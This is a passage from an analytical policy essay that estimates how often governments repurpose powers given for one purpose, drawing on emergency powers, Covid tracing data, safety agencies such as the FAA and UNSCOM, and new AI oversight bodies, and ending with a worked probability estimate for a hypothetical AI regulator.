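A much larger dataset addresses a different question, whether democracies are more likely to erode during states of emergency. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) compared periods with and without a state of emergency in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, and found that democracies were 59 percent more likely to erode during one. This is a relative increase, so if 5 in 100 democracies would otherwise have eroded over some period, the result implies that about 8 in 100 would under an emergency.

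The outcome is an overall decline in a country's democratic attributes, which isn't the same as repurposing. Britain froze Landsbanki's assets under an Act aimed at terrorism without becoming noticeably less democratic. A government could also damage democracy without repurposing any power, for instance by banning gatherings for far too long. The 59 percent therefore can't be used as a rate of repurposing, or as a multiplier for one.

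It is also a correlation. An emergency can help a leader push aside courts and parliament, the mechanism that *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) emphasises. But a leader already weakening democracy may be quicker to declare an emergency, and a war or an economic collapse could cause both the emergency and the decline. The 2019 paper allows for this by calling emergencies a potential symptom of a seriously ill democracy, as well as something that may speed up its decline.

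Hungary fits the symptom reading better, since the Israel Democracy Institute dates the country's rapid decline from 2010, a decade before the government declared its Covid emergency. India shows a different weakness in counting declared emergencies, which is that the count could miss undeclared ones. According to the same institute, Narendra Modi's government has also relied on presidential orders that amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

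*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers three ways in which terrorism might damage democracy: emergency powers, a growing repressive state and populist politics. It tentatively favours the last two. If that is right, some of the democratic decline that follows a terrorist attack would have happened without an emergency declaration.

Covid came closer to a natural test, because nearly every country faced the same threat at about the same time. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell et al., 2021) scored 144 countries on whether their responses violated democratic standards. Some governments committed serious violations and others did not, and the violations were not associated with lower death rates. In *The Bound Executive* (2021), Ginsburg and Versteeg found that courts, legislatures and regional governments restrained leaders in many countries.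 These findings agree with Lührmann and Rooney that emergencies are dangerous under some leaders, but fit poorly with the stronger idea that declaring an emergency reliably starts a democratic decline.

### Why some powers spread and others lapsed

Stored data made the clearest difference among the health cases. TraceTogether, Luca and the Western Australian system all produced records that officials could retrieve. Germany's official Corona-Warn-App mostly kept contact records on people's own phones, so there was no central list for the police to request. Keeping records on phones is better protection than a legal ban, as the Luca case suggests, because it doesn't depend on officials obeying the ban.

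Demand from other agencies mattered too. Police forces already wanted to know who had been near a crime, and within two years they had used health records to find out in at least three countries (Singapore, Germany and Australia). Tax inspectors and ordinary detectives must have wanted SWIFT's records as well, but there is no documented case of the records spreading to them. The 2010 agreement's narrow purpose and outside overseers may have prevented this, though secrecy could also explain the lack of evidence.

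Broad wording seems a more likely explanation in the financial cases. IEEPA's "unusual and extraordinary threat" and the British test of harm to the economy left room for uses that few people had in mind when legislators debated the laws. But IEEPA's wording hardly changed between 1977 and 2025, so it can't explain the timing of the tariffs. Presidents had held back largely because of what they thought they could or should do, and none of the six features proposed for matching captures that. A coder could record, as a seventh feature, whether anything besides the office-holder's self-restraint prevents the new use.

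Expiry dates worked only when someone other than the holder of a power controlled its renewal, or when the holder no longer wanted it. Most governments closed their tracing apps once Covid became less of a threat, because the apps cost money and few people still used them. Emergencies under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) expire after a year unless the president renews them, which presidents can do by publishing a notice. Seven successive presidents renewed the Iranian emergency of 1979.

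## Technical-safety agencies as a reference class

The agencies that inspect aircraft and reactors have strong powers and a fairly good reputation, which makes them an attractive comparison for a new regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground every aircraft of a given model, and few passengers worry that it will do so to punish somebody. It is plausible that governments seldom repurpose such agencies, but estimating how often they do requires a count of all the agencies, as well as of those that were repurposed.

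### Sixteen safety bodies

A fair list has to include bodies that nobody has complained about. One simple rule is to take a leading American body and a leading British body in each of six fields (aviation, nuclear power, medicines, chemical plants, railways and accident investigation) and add four international weapons inspectorates. Anyone writing this rule today already knows that spies used one of the four inspectorates, so the selection isn't blind to outcomes.

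| Body | Founding purpose | Main powers | A later addition | Known other use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA (US, 1958) | Safe, efficient use of airspace | Certify and ground aircraft, close airspace | Commercial space launches | Finding a politician's plane, 2003; two disputed flight bans |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (US, 1975) | Civilian nuclear safety | License reactors, order shutdowns | More kinds of radioactive material | Not searched |
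| Food and Drug Administration (US, 1906) | Stopping adulterated or mislabelled food and drugs | Approve medicines, inspect factories | Tobacco | Morning-after pill, 2000s |
| Chemical Safety Board (US, 1998) | Finding causes of chemical accidents | Investigate, recommend | Compulsory accident reports | Not searched |
| Federal Railroad Administration (US, 1967) | Railway safety | Inspect, fine, issue emergency orders | Larger passenger-rail grants | Not searched |
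| National Transportation Safety Board (US, 1967) | Finding causes of transport accidents | Investigate, recommend | Help for victims' families | Not searched |
| Civil Aviation Authority (UK, 1972) | Regulating civil aviation | License airlines, restrict flights | Spaceflight | Not searched |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation (UK, 2011) | Nuclear safety and security | License sites, stop work | Checks on nuclear material after Brexit | Not searched |
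| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (UK, 2003) | Safe medicines and devices | License medicines, inspect factories | Biological standards | Not searched |
| Health and Safety Executive (UK, 1975) | Safety at work, including chemical plants | Inspect, stop work, prosecute | High-rise buildings | Not searched |
| Office of Rail and Road (UK, 2004) | Economic regulation of railways | License operators, inspect | Rail safety, then major roads | Not searched |
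| Air Accidents Investigation Branch (UK, 1915) | Finding causes of air accidents | Investigate, recommend | Spaceflight accidents | Not searched |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (1957) | Promoting peaceful nuclear energy and checking that it stays peaceful | Inspect nuclear sites | Verifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Not searched |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (1997) | Verifying the chemical weapons ban | Inspect sites | Naming who used chemical weapons in Syria | Not searched |
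| UNSCOM (1991–1999) | Removing Iraq's banned weapons | Inspect any site in Iraq | Long-term monitoring | American eavesdropping |
| UNMOVIC (1999–2007) | Finishing UNSCOM's work | The same | None | Not searched |

The search for political and security uses covered only the FAA and UNSCOM by name, so "not searched" doesn't mean that an agency had no such uses. The search found news reports, official documents and statements by campaign groups, so it favours cases that somebody had already exposed.

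In *Tummino v. Torti* (2009), a federal judge found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had departed from its normal procedures under political pressure when it restricted sales of the morning-after pill. The FDA reviews medicines to check that they are safe and effective, so this was probably repurposing against the text of the law.

Most of the later additions came with new powers, so they count as separate grants. The chemical weapons inspectors are a more doubtful case. In 2018 member states voted to let them determine who had carried out attacks in Syria, not only whether an attack had happened. This work still addresses the problem of chemical weapons, so a coder following the same-problem test would record no new purpose.

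### Planes, protests and a trade dispute

On 12 May 2003, Democratic members of the Texas legislature left the state to block a vote on new electoral districts. The office of Tom DeLay, the Republican majority leader in the US House of Representatives, asked the FAA about a plane belonging to one of them, Pete Laney. According to a letter from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2003), a senator then requested an investigation. *Federal Aviation Administration Efforts to Locate Aircraft N711RD* (Mead 2003) reported the results to Congress. The privacy group EPIC obtained the FAA's phone recordings, and its *FAA Conversations Obtained Under the FOIA on the Texas Democrats* concludes that callers misled FAA staff into thinking the request was part of a formal congressional investigation. The FAA tracks flights to keep them safe, so using its staff to find an absent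 politician was repurposing, even if the staff didn't know it.

The two flight bans are harder to code. In August 2014 the FAA restricted flights over Ferguson, Missouri, during protests about a police shooting. The Los Angeles Times article *Officials deny Ferguson no-fly zone was designed to keep out media* (2014) quotes a recording in which an FAA official explained that a modified ban would let airliners land but "still keep news people out". Officials replied that no media outlet had objected to the restrictions. The recording is good evidence that FAA staff knew the ban would keep reporters out, but weaker evidence that this was its purpose.

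In January 2026 the FAA banned drones within 3,000 horizontal feet of Department of Homeland Security buildings and vehicles. According to DroneXL (2026), this was the first such ban to cover the department's ground vehicles, including unmarked and moving ones. A drone pilot therefore couldn't know whether a flight was legal. Rob Levine, a photojournalist in Minneapolis who had been filming protests against immigration enforcement, stopped flying and sued. In April the FAA withdrew the ban and issued an advisory without penalties (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Journalist’s lawsuit prompts FAA to abandon no fly zone near DHS vehicles*, 2026; News From The States, *FAA drops ban on drones near DHS operations following Minnesota photojournalist’s lawsuit*, 2026). The Reporters Committee, whose lawyers represented Levine, calls the ban unconstitutional, but no court had ruled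 when the FAA withdrew it. Because the FAA can restrict airspace for security as well as safety, "disputed" is the fairest entry for both bans.

In another FAA case, a threatened repurposing apparently didn't happen. In January 2026 President Trump announced that he was "decertifying" Canadian business jets because Canada hadn't certified several models made by Gulfstream, an American rival. Decertification would have grounded the Canadian jets in the United States. *Trump expands trade war with Canada, threatening 50% aircraft tariff* (Price and Gillies, 2026) quotes the aviation lecturer John Gradek as saying, "Decertification for trade reasons does not happen." Existing rules seem to let the FAA revoke a certificate only for safety reasons. White House staff soon played down the threat, according to McGill University's *Trump's threats of Canadian aircraft decertification unlikely to happen*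 (2026).

Canada certified the Gulfstream jets weeks later (Newsday, 2026). The threat may have worked without the FAA doing anything, though Canada might have certified the jets anyway. A coder should enter this as a refused proposal, because the FAA held the power and never used it.

### UNSCOM and the hidden antennas

The UN Security Council created UNSCOM after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. Its inspectors could enter any site immediately. American intelligence agencies used this access in two eavesdropping operations, which a coder should distinguish.

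UNSCOM's leaders knew about the first eavesdropping operation. Iraq was hiding weapons, and inspectors wanted to overhear the security units that moved them. Time reported that Israel's Mossad provided scanners, which inspectors carried around the country in backpacks. The United States later installed its own listening equipment at UNSCOM's request. It gave UNSCOM's chairman and his American deputy the intercepted material relevant to disarmament and kept other material, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Press reports said the information helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. The Clinton administration argued that this was Iraq's fault, since the same institutions guarded both the weapons and the regime. That overlap explains how the Americans came to have the material, but choosing bombing targets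 was still a different purpose from disarmament.

The second operation is a much clearer case. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and from March 1996 it sent their pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. In *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, Gellman (1999) reported that the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in them. The antennas picked up ordinary Iraqi military communications, which had almost nothing to do with banned weapons. One UNSCOM inspector said the UN had no interest in an Iraqi corps's "troop rotation policy".

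The operation probably happened roughly as Gellman described, although his sources were anonymous and Rolf Ekeus, who had led UNSCOM until 1997, didn't believe them. Ekeus pointed out that Iraqi technicians regularly took the stations apart and would have noticed anything odd. But American spokesmen who had earlier denied placing covert agents in UNSCOM declined to repeat the denial, and Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the White House and the State Department refused to comment directly.

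The UNSCOM case also shows how slowly such cases can come to light. Some UNSCOM staff noticed unexplained radio bursts. An Iranian agent guessed that Americans were listening from the UN's headquarters in Baghdad. Britain intercepted the agent's message and in May 1997 asked the Americans about it. The public learned of the eavesdropping nearly two years later. American officials had thought discovery so unlikely that they accepted the risk of discrediting arms inspections.

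UNSCOM depended on governments for most of its staff and equipment, which probably made the spying much easier. In 1991, its first year, American team leaders reported directly to Washington until Ekeus stopped them. The UN changed these arrangements when it replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. Blix (2002), in *Fifth General Training Course for future UNMOVIC Inspectors*, explained that the new inspectors had UN contracts forbidding them to take instructions from governments, and that 0.8 percent of Iraq's oil sales under a UN programme paid for the work. Governments could still give the inspectors intelligence but would get none back. *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, a chapter of Britain's Iraq Inquiry, says the decision to replace UNSCOM reflected the spying allegations.

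An American spokesman called Iraq "a unique case" because countries accept other arms inspections voluntarily. UNSCOM is certainly a poor match for a domestic regulator, since the Americans were bombing the country it inspected. But the earlier list of features to match included "demand from other agencies", and the UNSCOM case suggests also checking, more specifically, whether the inspectors work for somebody who wants the information.

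### Does the FCC belong on the list?

Congress created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1934 to regulate radio and wire communication. It licenses local television stations but not the national networks (Fortune, 2026). In September 2025 its chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. WBHM's *Jimmy Kimmel’s suspension shows power of FCC’s Brendan Carr* quotes Carr's warning to broadcasters: "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." Nexstar, which operates 28 ABC affiliates, said it would pull Kimmel's show, and ABC suspended it (Fortune, 2025). The suspension lasted six days.

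Carr went further in 2026. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr targets news outlets* (2026), he threatened broadcasters' licences in March over their coverage of the war with Iran. In April the FCC ordered all eight ABC-owned stations to apply for renewal at least two years early. It cited possible unlawful discrimination, but in July Carr said the review would also consider ABC's decision not to air a speech by President Trump. ABC sued, and on 25 November a federal judge temporarily blocked the reviews, writing, "This is not a close case." The FCC says she got the facts and the law wrong.

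This is repurposing if the baseline is the allocation of frequencies. The statutory text is a more ambiguous baseline, because the Communications Act requires the FCC to serve the "public interest" but also bans censorship. The FCC had regulated some content before, for instance by requiring balanced coverage of controversial issues until 1987. Punishing a network for criticising the president is hard to reconcile with any of these baselines. Carr's threat is enough for an entry, unlike the threat in the Canadian aircraft case, because Carr leads the body that holds the power.

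The list of sixteen excludes the FCC because television signals aren't a dangerous technology. Adding it without Ofcom, its British counterpart, would just add a known case. All the figures below are minimums because most of the agencies haven't been searched.

| Class | Bodies | With a known case | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| National safety bodies | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| National and international safety bodies | 16 | 3 | 19% |
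| The same, plus communications regulators | 18 | 4 | 22% |
| Communications regulators only | 2 | 1 | 50% |

Including or excluding the FCC changes the broad class very little, but it matters a great deal to someone who thinks communications regulators are the best comparison, because the FCC is then half the evidence.

Danger is also a questionable criterion for the reference class, since it isn't an obvious cause of repurposing. The FCC's broad "public interest" standard and presidents' concern with what its licensees broadcast are more likely causes. A reactor operator publishes little that a president would want to censor. So a regulator whose licensees publish or produce speech may be closer to the FCC than to a nuclear inspectorate, however dangerous the technology is.

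### The opposite failure

A safety body can also fail by doing too little. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf, under a delegation system that Congress had encouraged. New software on the aircraft could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the model three days after the second crash, when most other major aviation authorities had done so.

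A 2020 report by the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", along with mistakes and secrecy at Boeing. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, is part of the explanation. But Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, which could also happen to an independent regulator.

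The coding sheet would show no new purpose for the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX, because its official purpose was still safety. It should show a weaker safeguard, because the manufacturer's employees were checking the manufacturer's work. A study that counted only repurposing would miss one of the worst failures in the FAA's history.

Reducing the risk of repurposing can increase the risk of capture, and vice versa. Delegating work to a company limits officials' ability to change that work, but also their ability to find out about it. Combining promotion and regulation in one body is also risky. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

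### Why the rate might be low

If a proper search found few cases, the agencies' narrow powers would be a likely reason. Three of the sixteen bodies mainly investigate accidents and make recommendations, so they would be of little use to a minister who wanted to punish an airline. The FAA can do far more damage, but its rules tie certificates to safety, which made the threat against the Canadian jets difficult to carry out.

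Openness probably helps too. Unlike the antennas in Iraq, which nobody had to disclose, an FAA flight ban has to be published so that pilots can obey it. Levine therefore knew about the drone ban at once and got rid of it within three months.

Expert staff may refuse improper requests. Karl Moore of McGill University expected the FAA's officials to put safety before politics in the Canadian dispute. His prediction seems to have been right, but it covers only one case. Expertise was less useful in 2003, when the staff apparently didn't know what the request was for.

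Few cases may be known because few people are looking for them. The evidence of what FAA staff said in 2003 and 2014 came from recordings of their phone calls that outsiders obtained. An agency that doesn't record its calls could have done the same things and still appear to have no cases. It is therefore risky to assume that a search would find even half of all cases at agencies that get less public attention.

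### Research on agencies and their mandates

No study seems to have counted how often safety agencies' powers are repurposed, but political scientists have counted how often agencies are terminated and how often their stated missions change.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) found that 251 of 426 American agencies created since 1946 had ceased to exist by the end of 1997. Lewis gives this as 62 percent, but the correct figure is 59 percent, as given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman had found that only 27 of 421 agencies, or 6 percent, had died. Kaufman had left out agencies that were created after 1923 and gone by 1973, so his sample favoured survivors. This bias, the reverse of the newspaper-list problem, greatly lowered the death rate he found.

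Ending an agency often doesn't end its powers. Lewis notes that Congress usually transfers an agency's functions, as it did when it replaced the Interstate Commerce Commission with a board in the Department of Transportation. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) draw a similar distinction in Britain between ending an agency and ending a policy. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) found that the risk of termination for American agencies peaked about five years after their creation. A study of repurposing should therefore follow each power to its next holder, or it will lose track of many powers within a decade.

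Mission changes are closer to the question of how often public powers are repurposed. *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) compared the yearly mission statements of 142 independent American agencies from 1933 to 2011, including the FAA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its predecessor, the National Transportation Safety Board and the FCC. On average, an agency added 0.115 purposes a year, or about one every nine years. Agencies varied widely, with 42 never changing their mission and 13 changing it at least 20 times.

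These figures track changes in agencies' stated purposes, not how often their powers are repurposed. The agencies write the statements, and Boin and colleagues warn that a stated mission may mask what an organisation does. The FAA, for example, was used to look for Texas legislators but presumably never listed that among its purposes. An agency can also gain a new purpose along with a new power, without any existing power being repurposed. The coders agreed on 94.8 percent of entries in a sample of 20 agencies, but much of that agreement could be chance, because most agencies changed nothing in most years.

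One result suggests a reason for agencies to stick to their remit. Agencies that changed their mission two years before Congress changed the law faced about four times the normal risk of termination, while those that changed it two years afterwards faced a much lower risk than normal. The study can't show that changing early caused the higher risk, because agencies already in trouble may be more likely to change early.

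### Bounds for the list

If a thorough search of the other 13 bodies found no cases, the exact zero-case bound would still allow for up to 21 percent of such bodies being repurposed at some point. If the search would have caught only half of all cases, the bound would rise to 41 percent. Both figures would be too low as bounds for safety bodies in general, because the 13 exclude the three bodies with known cases.

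For the whole list, three cases in sixteen is a rate of 19 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 46 percent. This again assumes that the other 13 bodies have no cases, and it combines bodies that have existed for anywhere from 8 to 120 years.

A yearly rate adjusts for the bodies' different ages. Counting each body as one grant, and its years only up to its first known repurposing, if any (2003 for the FAA, about 2004 for the FDA and 1996 for UNSCOM), gives roughly 730 grant-years. Three cases give a rate of 0.004 a year, or a 4 percent chance of repurposing over ten years, with an interval of about 1 to 11 percent. The figure for the four financial laws was 22 percent when measured against their text.

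Some of that gap arises because the financial laws are famous cases, while most of the safety bodies were not searched for cases. The 4 percent is best treated as a minimum, since finding one case at each of three more bodies would roughly double it.

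## Estimating the rate for AI oversight bodies

AI oversight bodies are too new to have a known repurposing rate, so any estimate has to be based on how often older powers were repurposed. The first choice is whether to compare the new body with similar agencies or to compare each of its powers with similar powers.

### Matching the agency or the power

The FAA's record is a good reason to choose reference classes by power rather than by agency. Its staff once helped to find a politician's plane, and it has issued two disputed flight bans, but it has apparently never withdrawn an aircraft certificate for a reason unrelated to safety. A regulator that tests AI models and also keeps a list of computing customers would hold one power similar to certifying aircraft and another similar to keeping a population register, so the average rate of repurposing for safety agencies would not describe either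 power very well.

Powers also tend to outlast agencies, since Congress usually transfers the functions of an agency it abolishes. The more powers an agency has, the more likely it is that at least one will be repurposed. If an agency has five powers, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being repurposed over ten years, the chance that at least one is repurposed in that time is 41 percent.

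The case for matching agencies is that the same chairman and president influence everything an agency does. Someone willing to use broadcasting licences against a critic would probably be willing to use other powers too. That is a good reason to treat an agency's powers as related, but each power still needs its own comparison.

### Five powers and their closest matches

The table scores typical versions of the five powers on the features that plausibly cause repurposing. A 0 means the feature is mostly absent, and a 2 means it is strong. The last column combines outside review with whether anything besides officials' self-restraint prevents a new use.

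| Power | Reusable data | Secrecy | Broad wording | Demand from other agencies | Emergency origin | Few outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Model testing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Computing and customer records | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Licensing | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Orders to halt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

These scores are judgements, and a well-drafted law could change most of them. Adding them up would be a mistake, because nobody has measured how much each feature matters.

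*Incident reporting* most resembles the accident reports that companies send to transport and chemical investigators. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that include it, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law lets the state's emergency office pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, so it already permits a good deal of sharing. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance elsewhere.

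The demand score is high because the Federal Trade Commission asked AI companies in October 2026 for documents about security incidents. Only requests made before a law passes count, so this one is evidence about a future federal reporting law but not about California's, which passed in 2025.

*Model testing* looks like aircraft certification. Specialists ask a fairly narrow technical question, the company knows about the test, and the results contain little about private individuals. But a language model can produce political opinions, so testing one is also a little like regulating broadcasting.

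*Computing and customer records* have the worst scores. They resemble communications data because they show who used a service and when, and they resemble identity registers because they connect an account to a verified person. Tax, immigration and police officers would have obvious uses for them, and the customers might never find out that their records had been used.

*Licensing* produces little data that others want, but it lets officials grant or refuse an approval that a company badly needs. The closest match is medicines licensing if the law names specific dangers, and broadcast licensing if it uses a phrase like "the public interest". The United States has no general federal licence for AI models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that an executive order in June ruled out mandatory licensing before release.

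*Orders to halt* fall between the grounding of an aircraft and an emergency economic power. An order is closer to a grounding if an inspector has to cite a technical fault to issue it, and closer to an emergency power if a minister has to cite a threat to the nation. The House "kill switch" bill is closer to an emergency power, since it followed a hacking incident and gives the decision to the Department of Homeland Security.

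### New names, new powers and an old one

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It also told the centre to assess foreign AI systems and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

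Both are changes of priority. Neither institute could force a company to hand over a model, so there was no legal power to repurpose. Giving prosecutors or trade negotiators the results that companies supplied for safety research would have repurposed the data, but there is no public evidence that either institute did this. The changes came quickly, within twenty months of governments announcing the institutes in November 2023. By comparison, the American agencies that Boin and colleagues studied added a purpose about once every nine years.

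CAISI has already done something close to grading a model's politics. In September 2025 it published test results for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. It needed no special access, because anyone can download those models. Running the same test on an unreleased American model that a company had submitted for a security check would be much harder to defend.

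American companies can now submit such models under a voluntary framework, and the order behind it asks them to share previews of powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration finalised the framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so coders can't check later uses against its text. A statute would help, and in June a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

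Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them itself, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. The European Commission, which the office belongs to, can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Each demand for information has to state its purpose, which would give a coder an unusually precise baseline. The underlying law provides a much less precise one, because the "systemic risks" it covers include harm to "society as a whole".

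The AI Office has no known repurposings, but it has only about four months of exposure, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of nine repurposings a year.

The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic applies an old power to a new subject. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the investigation on 30 September, and *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported formal demands for documents two weeks later. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), relying on one unnamed person, reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

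The FTC's power covers unfair or deceptive business practices. Advertising strong safeguards while hiding serious incidents would be a fairly ordinary case of deception, so if the FTC pursued a company for it, a coder should record no new purpose under either baseline. The coding could change if the FTC used its demands for documents to punish a company for its political views. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

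### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest repurposing so far involves a power that Congress created to protect military computer systems from sabotage. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces the power's history. In 2010 Congress worried that a globalised technology industry was exposing military systems to attack, so it let the Secretary of Defense exclude suppliers from sensitive systems because of "supply chain risk". It defined this as the risk that an "adversary" would sabotage or otherwise subvert those systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence, terrorists or other hostile elements.

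In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree or be designated a supply chain risk. He also raised the possibility of compelling it to supply Claude under a law for companies essential to national security. He announced the designation on 27 February and formalised it on 3 March.

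The government argued in court that Anthropic had become so hostile that it might corrupt a future version of Claude, but conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. On 27 August the district court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for criticism, and that an open disagreement over contract terms didn't fit the law's definition. The government's own emails weakened its case. A day after the formal designation, the official who had written the risk assessment told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

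Hegseth had also relied on a second law, from 2018. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority found the law doesn't require bad intent, so what Anthropic did mattered, not why. Judge Henderson dissented, concluding from the same text and its history that Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The full court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to one.

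A coder therefore has to classify the same decision differently depending on the law and the baseline. Under the first law, the decision is repurposing by both baselines. Under the 2018 law, it isn't repurposing when measured against the text, as long as the appeals ruling stands. It probably is when measured against the public justification, since Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's own words describe other threats.

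| Event | Against the text | Against the public justification | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute, 2025 | No legal power to measure | Remit narrowed, crime emphasised | Change of priority |
| American institute, 2025 | No legal power to measure | Remit changed | Change of priority |
| EU AI Office, 2026 | None known | None known | New grant |
| FTC demands, 2026 | No | No | Old power, new subject |
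| Pentagon, older law | Yes | Yes | Repurposing |
| Pentagon, 2018 law | No, pending a rehearing request | Probably | Repurposing by the second baseline |

The Pentagon was acting as a customer, so this case doesn't belong in a rate for AI oversight bodies, but it is good evidence of motive. Using an order to halt as pressure in a contract dispute had been only a hypothetical concern, and an American official has now used a comparable power in much that way.

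### Can a design make creep visible?

China has built a system that connects AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, to verified people. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), who built the system, describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* and expected it to launch publicly in the third quarter of 2026. It is similar to a register of AI customers, but divided between two government bodies.

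The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity and issues a reference number. The State Information Center receives the number without the name and records which agents belong to that number. A shop or website that deals with an agent sees neither the name nor the number. To find out who is behind an agent, an investigator has to compel the State Information Center to disclose the reference number and then compel the ministry to match it to a name.

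This slows a trace and leaves a record at each body, but a trace is still possible because both bodies belong to the same state and only policy and law restrain the investigator. He and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that officials who start by tracing serious criminals may move on to administrative offences, civil disputes or routine surveillance. They recommend an independent overseer, expiry dates for the tracing rules and published totals of traces, but present these as reforms the system still needs.

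Privacy and auditing conflict here. Each body can log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs, because doing so would reveal who owned which agent. An auditor might therefore see a suspicious number of requests but be unable to check what any of them was for.

He and colleagues also published the questions they intend to answer after the launch, including how often investigators used the tracing mechanism. They promised not to treat a low or zero count as vindication, since it could also mean the system was young or had few users. This is a good practice that other AI bodies could copy. But government rules may prevent them from publishing the number, and a total alone would have the same gap as the British communications-data figures. To detect function creep, the two bodies would also have to publish the legal purpose of each trace, and somebody independent would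 have to check a sample.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a new regulator gets three powers, with these invented chances that officials will repurpose each within ten years: 40 percent for customer records, 10 percent for incident reports and 5 percent for model testing. If the three are independent, the chance that none is repurposed is

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.513,

so the chance that at least one is repurposed is 49 percent.

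The power over customer records accounts for most of the estimated risk. Removing it lowers the estimate to 14.5 percent, whereas removing model testing lowers it only to 46 percent. If the inputs are ranked roughly correctly, a legislature that wanted to remove one power would reduce the risk most by removing the one over customer records.

The result moves a long way when the comparison class changes.

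| Assumption | Records | Reports | Testing | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting inputs | 40% | 10% | 5% | 49% |
| Records match the identity systems, uncorrected | 80% | 10% | 5% | 83% |
| Records match the identity systems, with a strong correction for fame | 12% | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Testing becomes political, as in broadcasting (a guess) | 40% | 10% | 30% | 62% |
| All match the safety bodies | 4% | 4% | 4% | 12% |
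| All match the financial laws, by their text | 22% | 22% | 22% | 53% |
| All match the financial laws, by their justification | 37% | 37% | 37% | 75% |

The range from 12 to 83 percent is more informative than the 49 percent figure. None of the borrowed rates comes from a proper random sample. The safety figure is a minimum, and the identity figures cover each system's whole lifetime rather than ten years. Someone who wanted a single number could pool a broad class with a few close matches, but would still have to justify the choice of broad class.

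Whether the three powers are independent has a limited effect on the chance that officials repurpose at least one. That chance is at least 40 percent, the figure for customer records alone, even if the same bad administration would misuse all three powers or none. It would be 55 percent, the sum of the inputs, if no two were ever repurposed together. Dependence has a much larger effect on the chance of the worst outcome, that officials repurpose all three, which is 0.2 percent if the powers are independent but could be as high as 5 percent if they aren't.

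### Do past rates transfer to AI?

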